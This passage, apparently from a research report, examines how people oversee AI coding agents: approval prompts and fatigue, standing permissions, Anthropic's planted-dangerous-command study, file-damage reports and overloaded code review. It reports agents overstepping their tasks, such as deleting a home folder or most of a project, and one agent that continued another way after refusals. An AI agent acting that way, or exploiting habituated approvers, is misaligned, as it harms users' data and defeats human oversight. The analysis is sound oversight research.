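The detector is a form of staff monitoring. It records the names of tools and not what people do with them, but a year of hourly results would show when each employee tends to work with an agent. In France, an employer must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and one with at least 50 employees must also consult their representatives. Canale and Soulis propose running the detector in a real organisation for a few weeks and reporting only total counts. Even if the detector missed some agents, this would give a better idea of how common unapproved agents are than asking managers what they have noticed.

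### Amazon's engineers ask for a different agent

Employees are sometimes open about preferring another tool. In November 2025, Amazon told its engineers in a memo that Kiro was now its recommended coding tool. It would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to support others, Reuters reported. The month before, Amazon had labelled Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, briefly had the same label, until a reporter asked about it.

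TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reports that Amazon engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production code, the code that runs live products, though the company had not banned the tool completely. By February 2026, about 1,500 employees had backed a request on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt it formally. They argued that the restrictions slowed their work. Some also had to sell Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers, and one warned that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

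Kiro already ran on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, so the dispute was mainly about the software around the model. That software determines which tools an agent can call and when it asks for approval, and it can make a large difference to someone who uses it all day. A company also has to assess that software before giving an agent access to its code, so Amazon had a reason to approve only a few agents.

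About half a year after the memo, Amazon made Claude Code available to its engineers and said Codex would follow a week later. Both would run through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, treats the decision as a partial surrender to employees. Their request probably helped, but Amazon also had business reasons, since it had invested in Anthropic and OpenAI and was now offering their coding agents on its cloud.

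Amazon said that 83 per cent of its engineers were using Kiro, up from roughly 70 per cent in the earlier report. The engineers may not have preferred it, since the company had been pushing them to use it and some employees had cheated on a Kiro leaderboard.

The engineers used the forum to ask for the restriction to change instead of quietly getting past it, so their request was not a workaround. Amazon learned which tool they wanted, why, and roughly how many people agreed, and could then provide it through a service it controlled. If the same 1,500 people had used Claude Code through personal accounts, Amazon might have seen only that some engineers were using Kiro less than expected. Some may have done that too, but the reporting gives no figures for covert use.

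Asking openly is easier for some employees than others. Amazon's engineers had a forum where hundreds of colleagues had already signed, and they could argue for a well-known product their company sold. In Marta's office, Tom would have to make the case alone. If his unapproved agent had already merged customer records, he would also have to admit to breaking the rules to show how well it worked.

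## Approval prompts and standing permissions

Employees who keep to the approved agent must still answer its approval prompts, which are often a person's last chance to stop an action before it happens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 production systems and found that 15 of them ask for approval during a task. Of the kinds of control it surveyed, only these prompts pause the agent until a person decides.

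### What a prompt asks of a person

To answer a prompt well, a person has to predict what the action will do and decide whether she wants that. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that this is harder than reviewing code. A programmer reviewing code has the finished text in front of her and can come back to it later. A prompt interrupts her during a task and concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Some effects, such as the agent reading a file of passwords, may never show up in the code.

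Coding agents often ask for approval to run shell commands, and the text of a command can be a poor guide to its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that runs a project's setup program. The command looks routine, but anyone who approves it is allowing whatever the program contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde (~). An unescaped tilde in a command stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that instead. Even someone who read the command carefully would have needed to know what the tilde meant to spot the mistake.

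### Why people stop reading

Inattention to warnings was a problem long before AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Other studies found that people respond less to security warnings the more often they see them, an effect called habituation. A brain-imaging study that Wu and colleagues cite found less habituation when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

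People can stop reading approval prompts through habituation, without choosing to, but they may also decide that reading isn't worth the time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action and each prompt takes six seconds to read. An employee who reads them all would spend 100 minutes for each harmful action found. That is worthwhile if the action would take two days to put right, but not if it would take ten minutes. The company also has more reason than the employee to want the prompts read, because the employee gives up the time while the company and its customers bear most of the harm.

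Approval fatigue probably combines a wish to save time with habit. It matters which is stronger, because someone who is only saving time could still glance at each prompt for obvious danger, while someone who clicks out of habit may miss even that.

### What Claude Code users approve

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

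Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent for Claude Code. The rise could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that users do object to some requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants the program built another way, while she probably has no preference between two ways of listing files. People seem to engage when a question is about what they want. The contrast doesn't show how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

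Many users have also cut the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week.

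Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned prompts off or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. Someone who once told the agent to stop asking about a command that lists files counts the same in this figure as someone who works without prompts every day. A clearer figure is that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Those sessions gave users nothing to approve, so the 97 per cent describes only the other sessions, where users could still refuse.

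It is not known how many of these choices were workarounds. Some developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where a mistake can do little damage, and some employers let their staff choose the settings. Other cases are closer to the workarounds that Alter described. Anthropic says that Gusto, a software company, adopted Anthropic's automated check because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the prompts entirely. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it is consistent with the idea of a compliance budget.

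### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

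Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated classifier that reviewed each action in place of a person blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. It follows that 137 were caught by both and 110 by neither. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have raised the number caught from 937, with the check alone, to 943.

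Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That later rate is close to the 3 per cent of prompts that Claude Code users turn down in ordinary use, so the testers may by then have hardly been able to tell a dangerous command from any other. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

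The compliance budget and the research on habituation would both predict this decline. But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their normal work, or never have cared much about the prompts. Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous command at random. If late commands appeared mainly in sessions with many prompts, the people who saw them may have been fast clickers from the beginning.

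The main reason for caution about the 13.6 per cent figure is that the testers had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command that would erase her own project has a strong reason to stop. A tester in an environment that somebody else set up, and will presumably throw away, might reasonably approve the same command and get on with the assignment. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, just as some of the Norwegian nurses scanned drugs because an observer was there. But the lack of consequences probably had the larger effect, so developers working on their own code may well catch more.

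Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made the automated check the default for several of its subscription plans, and a low score for human reviewers helped to justify the change. The announcement doesn't include the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Still, even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly six in ten, so prompts would not be a strong safeguard.

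In a second comparison, Anthropic used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and skills, and the sample leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. The results do show that serious harm gets past manual approval outside the laboratory. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

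Evidence of growing leniency also comes from outside the company. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Their approval rate for changes by GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points over time, but it barely moved for two other agents, which had few repeat reviewers. Better code could explain some of the rise. The reviewers were also judging finished code rather than actions in progress.

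### What practitioners say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. People could choose several answers, and many seem to mix these habits. For example, some check the file name first and read the rest only if they don't recognise it.

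Most respondents described sensible rules for deciding which requests to check closely. Three-quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read than do anything else. More than half said they would never let an agent see sensitive data or act with full administrator rights. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. If people followed these rules consistently, a 97 per cent approval rate would be no cause for concern, because they would focus on the few requests that needed attention.

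The same people also described how the rules break down. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A different interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. An employer that requires employees to use agents so that they save time imposes both the deadline and the prompts, and employees can't always meet the deadline and review the prompts carefully.

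Refusing a request can also be unsatisfying. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. An agent that finds a safer method after a refusal is doing what its makers intended, but a button that blocks one command gives people no easy way to say "don't do this at all."

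Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers more directly about lapses, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for a single type ranged from 21 per cent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 per cent, for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. But developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to do so for several risky types of action, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

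Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both their awareness of problems and their care in approving actions. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show what caused these patterns, but they make it unlikely that reminding developers of the dangers would be enough to get them to read prompts.

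How much autonomy developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. In the survey, differences between developers accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation, and differences between activities, such as testing or security work, for only 2 per cent. If an employer lets staff set their own standing permissions, those permissions may therefore reflect each person's habits more than the risk of the work. Those habits could still come from colleagues, as the research on how workarounds spread would suggest, but the survey didn't examine that.

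### Stated and observed care

The surveys suggest that people pay closer attention to permissions than the experiment does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 75 people (70.1 per cent) said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 reported close attention without claiming to read carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one tester in seven stopped an obviously dangerous command.

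Some of this gap is to be expected, because the survey respondents were volunteers interested in the subject and were thinking of their own work, not a test environment. A tester could also have read the command carefully and misjudged it. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so their 64 per cent is not a count of mistakes. Neither survey included observation of people answering prompts.

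People are poor judges of how well they have checked an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault. In 79 per cent of the cases where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. These participants were checking finished code and had time to look. An approval prompt gives people less information, and if they approve something harmful, they may not find out for days.

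A fair comparison would ask people how carefully they read approval prompts, then observe how the same people respond to a dangerous one in their own work. Nobody has published such a study. Until someone does, a staff survey is evidence of what employees consider good practice, but an employer can't use it to estimate what share of harmful actions they would stop.

### When the files are already gone

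Zhong and colleagues started instead from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 agents and came mostly from the issue pages where users report software faults. In 158 of them, harm had occurred, while the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label them all, and then checked its work.

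User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to make a good decision. A few reports had both problems. The agent's model was a contributing cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so user review was rarely the only failure.

These figures don't show how often prompts fail. People post about losing files but not about reading a prompt and clicking "no", so successful refusals are missing from the sample. We also don't know how many people ran agents without prompts and came to no harm. The reports can show how approval goes wrong. Users who faced hundreds of prompts in a session turned them off, knowing there was a risk, and users who kept them on sometimes couldn't tell what they were approving. Reading more carefully wouldn't help with either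 problem if the prompt doesn't show which files will change.

Several agents run commands in a sandbox and, when a command fails there, ask permission to run it outside. Some users turned the sandbox off because these requests kept coming. In another case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Alter found the same pattern in the factory with the grinding machine, where a temporary arrangement stayed in place after the reason for it had gone. This is especially likely to happen with a standing permission because, once the prompts stop, nothing reminds the user that the permission is still there.

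Where the reports made the outcome clear, 40 per cent of cases involved data that the user could not fully recover, and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair. In 42 per cent, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on. When data can't be recovered, a review after a missed prompt can only show the user what she has lost.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

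Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, half a year before the approval figures. It described a more encouraging trend among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

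Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Other research supports the idea that oversight involves more than answering prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes it as a changing set of practices that begins when developers configure an agent and plan its task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and about half said they set limits in advance. But 40.2 per cent also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase in interruptions less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

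The new method is better supervision only if experienced users stop more harmful actions, counting both refusals and interruptions. Anthropic didn't measure whether they do, and the interruption rate could have risen from 5 to 9 per cent even if they didn't. Suppose a new user interrupts the agent in five turns out of 100 and rejects a bad step at the prompt in another four. Once she turns prompts off, she has to interrupt in those four turns as well. Her interruption rate rises to 9 per cent, but she still stops the agent in nine turns out of 100.

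The averages may also combine experienced users who turn prompts off and rarely look at the screen with others who keep the prompts and interrupt constantly. Anthropic offers two other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and new users may approve each action simply because that was the default.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. A survey of developers by Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 65 per cent intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and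 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Correcting a misunderstanding can still prevent harm. In 76 of the file-damage reports, the agent was pursuing the wrong goal, and in 50 it went beyond the task, for example by deleting all of a project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created. Someone watching closely might have noticed the mistake and stopped the agent in time. This works best when the mistake unfolds slowly, but the typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and one command can delete a folder before the user has finished reading the command.

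Independent data offer little evidence that steering an agent makes its work safer. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding sessions that developers had chosen to make public. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back on the agent's work after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. They did both about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it together. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in the code written jointly. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users who correct an agent can evidently still miss security flaws.

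Experience with agents may not help people catch their mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between participants' experience with agentic tools and whether they dealt with the hidden faults, though skill in the programming language did help. People seem to learn how to get work out of an agent through practice, but to rely more on knowledge of the subject to spot its mistakes.

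Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. An intervention rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate, since either can change because of the person, the agent or the task.

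On this evidence, experienced users supervise individual actions less and may direct the work better, but nobody has shown that they stop more harmful actions. Still, they may not lose much protection by turning prompts off. If a user was approving her fiftieth prompt as carelessly as the testers did, the prompts would have helped her catch about one dangerous command in 20. She loses more if she was one of the people who still read requests to delete things.

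The balance could be worse outside software development. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to test and compare before release, and that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Interrupting Marta's agent would also not undo an email it had already sent.

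## Human review of finished work

An employee who approved an agent's actions without reading the approval prompts can still check the finished work. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described four forms of agent oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The final review has to catch whatever the other three missed, so an employer that loosens its approval prompts depends more on that review.

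### What a reviewer can see and undo

The colleague who checks a sample of Marta's corrected records doesn't see the steps that led to them. He can't tell from a corrected address whether the agent opened payment data along the way. He can fix a wrong address, but a parcel may already have gone there.

Software developers have a better arrangement, in which a developer or an agent working for one submits a set of proposed changes to a program, called a pull request. A colleague compares the old and new code line by line and then approves the changes or asks for corrections, usually before any customer uses them. The software that handles pull requests records who reviewed each one and what they wrote, so researchers can study thousands of reviews at once. But this review doesn't cover anything the agent did besides writing the code.

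### More work for the same reviewers

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and receives 40 pull requests, which gives her 15 minutes for each. If agents double the number to 80 and her hours stay the same, she has seven and a half minutes for each. She could still spend 15 minutes on each review if she let half of the pull requests through unread or left them waiting. If she left them waiting, the queue would grow by 40 a week. After ten weeks it would hold 400 pull requests, which would take her another ten weeks to review.

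More generally, suppose reviewers have *H* hours for *N* submissions, and they review a share *s* of them for an average of *t* hours each. Then:

*s* × *t* = *H*/*N*

If the number of finished changes (*N*) doubles, reviewers must either check a smaller share of them or spend less time on each, unless the employer provides more hours. Letting changes wait in a queue only postpones that choice. Halving the time per review does not necessarily halve the number of faults found, because some changes need only a glance, but reviewers also need time to work out which changes those are.

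AI can take over some of the reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. In interviews, developers suggested that people had turned to AI review because the volume was rising.

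### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

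The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The increase was therefore probably not mostly filler like the queries at MedTech Corp, although these figures don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

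The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the reviewers had tried to read every line in the same hours as before, they would have had less than a third as much time per line.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated AI review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests, and late in the study the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

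Because the volume had tripled, these percentages understate the change. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, about 110 had no human review and 390 had a written comment. By the end, the company was handling 3,100 in the same time. Roughly 650 of those had a comment, more than before, but the number with no human review had grown ninefold, to about 990.

Pull requests also began to queue. Before the increase, nine in ten accepted pull requests with a written human comment went from first draft to acceptance within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

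Like a scan in a hospital log, a silent approval doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong. But the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. If she had still been reading as carefully, she would probably have commented on more pull requests, unless the code had improved or AI reviewers had already raised her points.

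### What a revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that remove an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues also found that, in the week after the company accepted a pull request, developers whose pull request carried the company's AI label were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy repairing mistakes. These results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

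The revert rate is much weaker evidence that review still worked. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to remove that change instead of repairing it. The rate leaves out faults that developers fix with new code, security holes nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be hard to change later. Faults may also take longer to trace if fewer people have read the code.

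Effective oversight can fall sharply while the revert rate stays steady. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Reviewers stop 30, and the company later reverts ten of the 20 that get through, or about 1 per cent of all accepted changes. A year later developers submit 2,000 changes, but only 60 are faulty because the AI has improved. The overworked reviewers stop 20, and the company later reverts 20 of the 40 that get through. The revert rate is still about 1 per cent, but the share of faulty changes caught in review has fallen from 60 to 33 per cent, and twice as many have got through.

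He and colleagues could not count the faulty changes that reviewers should have stopped. They regard the company as a near-ideal setting for AI, with generous budgets and many new programs, so firms with older code may get different results.

### Whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently

Reviewers who are short of time could concentrate on AI-written code if they trusted it less. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do this by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label rather than the code.

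Participants' eyes rested longer on the labelled passages. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, to the time spent on one complicated 25-line passage but made little difference to very short ones. The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps usually indicate close, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

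Jump length is an indirect measure, since someone who reads a difficult line twice may make the same short jumps as someone who reads it once. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the extra time may have helped participants find faults. Each label also included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some checked the code against the request, much as the hospital computer checks a drug against the doctor's order.

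Participants had up to ten minutes for each file and no queue of other files. Records from open-source projects, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes, show how review happens in ordinary work. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people had written using a coding agent with others from the same projects that people appeared to have written alone. Of the accepted pull requests, 79 per cent of those written with an agent had no recorded review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8 per cent of the others. Projects also accepted the pull requests written with an agent faster. For contributors with no earlier code in the project, the average wait was about four hours with an agent and nearly four days without one.

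Distrust of AI would produce the opposite pattern. When an agent submitted work under its own account, more than 98 per cent of the accepted pull requests received a human comment or review. A person's name on the work may reassure reviewers that someone has already checked it.

The light review may have other explanations. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy tasks, but they did not examine the quality of the code or why review was light. They also identified newcomers based on the state of each project just before its first AI-assisted pull request. Some apparent newcomers may therefore have been trusted team members who joined later, which would make a four-hour wait less surprising.

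Other studies found more discussion of AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. It also cites a separate study in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip many of these pull requests and comment at length on those they do review.

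At the company that doubled its output, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were no less likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review there seems to have affected AI-written and human-written code alike.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. But by June 2026 reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46 per cent for the rest. The rest probably included some AI-written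 code too, since developers don't always leave a trace of the tool they used.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

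Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called this a user error that its systems had allowed to spread further than it should have. GeekWire reported that Amazon had also publicly rejected an earlier Financial Times report that its AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division.

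The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note described incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered only a single week. The labels "user error" and "AI-related" can also describe the same event, as when an engineer makes a mistake by following an agent's bad advice.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, reportedly wrote that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026). Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. As described, that requirement applied to changes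 to those systems whether or not anyone used AI.

If a company did adopt the reported sign-off rule, the first problem would be a shortage of reviewers' time. Suppose eight engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two senior colleagues split the reviews equally. At half an hour per change, each senior engineer would spend 20 hours a week on reviews. If the engineers doubled their output, that would rise to 40 hours. The evidence from He and colleagues suggests the senior engineers would approve more changes without comment, and the rest would wait in a queue.

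The rule would also give engineers a reason not to declare AI use, because an undeclared change would skip the wait. Most of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had at some point avoided revealing their use. A company can't easily check declarations against its tool logs. In the study by He and colleagues, 36 of the 113 developers whose logs showed no AI use had submitted at least one pull request with the company's AI label.

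Seniority should help when it brings relevant knowledge. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have stopped the mistake Amazon described. But a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied, because according to Amazon, no AI-written code was involved.

Amazon does not appear to have published figures showing whether the extra review worked. A fall in outages would be hard to interpret, since severe outages are rare and the company changed several things at once. In October 2026 it also revised its guideline for software engineers to stress outcomes over the tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). That may ease the pressure to submit AI-assisted work for its own sake, but it would not give reviewers more time.

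### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough if they also become worse at reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. It builds on what the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In Marta's case, the agent would handle the ordinary corrections, so she would get less practice at judging whether two records belong to the same firm and would know less about individual customers. Both would make her more likely to accept whatever the agent proposed.

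The claim about attention has the best support. Decades of research on automation have found that people watch a usually reliable system less closely, and the testers who missed more dangerous commands late in their sessions fit that pattern. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some felt distant from the code they had to review. The interviews are evidence that developers take these shortcuts, but they don't show that developers were more careful before they had agents.

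The evidence on skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between areas of the brain. But writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent's work, and less brain activity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean that someone has lost an ability. Salerno and colleagues mention a study in which students with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. A student who doesn't understand code that an agent wrote may still have the skill to work it out by reading it.

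The most speculative part of the argument is a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential effect. AI companies use people's responses to train their models, so if tired overseers approve poor work, the next model might learn to produce more of it. Confirming this would require tracing careless approvals into the training data and showing that they made a model's work worse.

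In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues discussed in the previous section, the users with the most experience of agents handled the hidden faults no worse than the others did. This is slight evidence that using agents doesn't quickly erode the ability to check their work. But the study was small, and the more experienced users may have been better programmers to begin with.

A better test would follow the same reviewers for a year, plant known faults in what they review, and randomly assign some of them to keep doing part of the work by hand. This would help employers tell whether careless approvals come from heavy workloads or lost skill, which look the same in the records. At the company that doubled its output, heavier workloads alone could explain the rise in silent approvals. If workload is the cause, reviewers should become more careful again as soon as they have more time, whereas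 lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

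## How much the safeguards catch once people have adapted

Employers use several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much the safeguards catch together depends on how employees respond to each one. A simple calculation can roughly estimate the total, and it shows that a company can follow the rules on human oversight and still miss most harmful actions.

### Combining the safeguards

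The calculation needs four numbers:

- *s* is the share of agent activity that takes place in approved tools.
- *a* is the share of that activity in which approval prompts appear.
- *h* is the chance that a person stops a harmful action when a prompt appears.
- *r* is the chance that a later review catches a harmful action in time.

A harmful action in an approved tool gets through only if the prompt and the review both fail. The prompt fails with probability 1 − *ah* and the review with probability 1 − *r*. If the two are independent, the share of all harmful actions caught is:

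*s* × [1 − (1 − *ah*)(1 − *r*)]

This assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly across all agent activity and that nothing catches those in unapproved tools.

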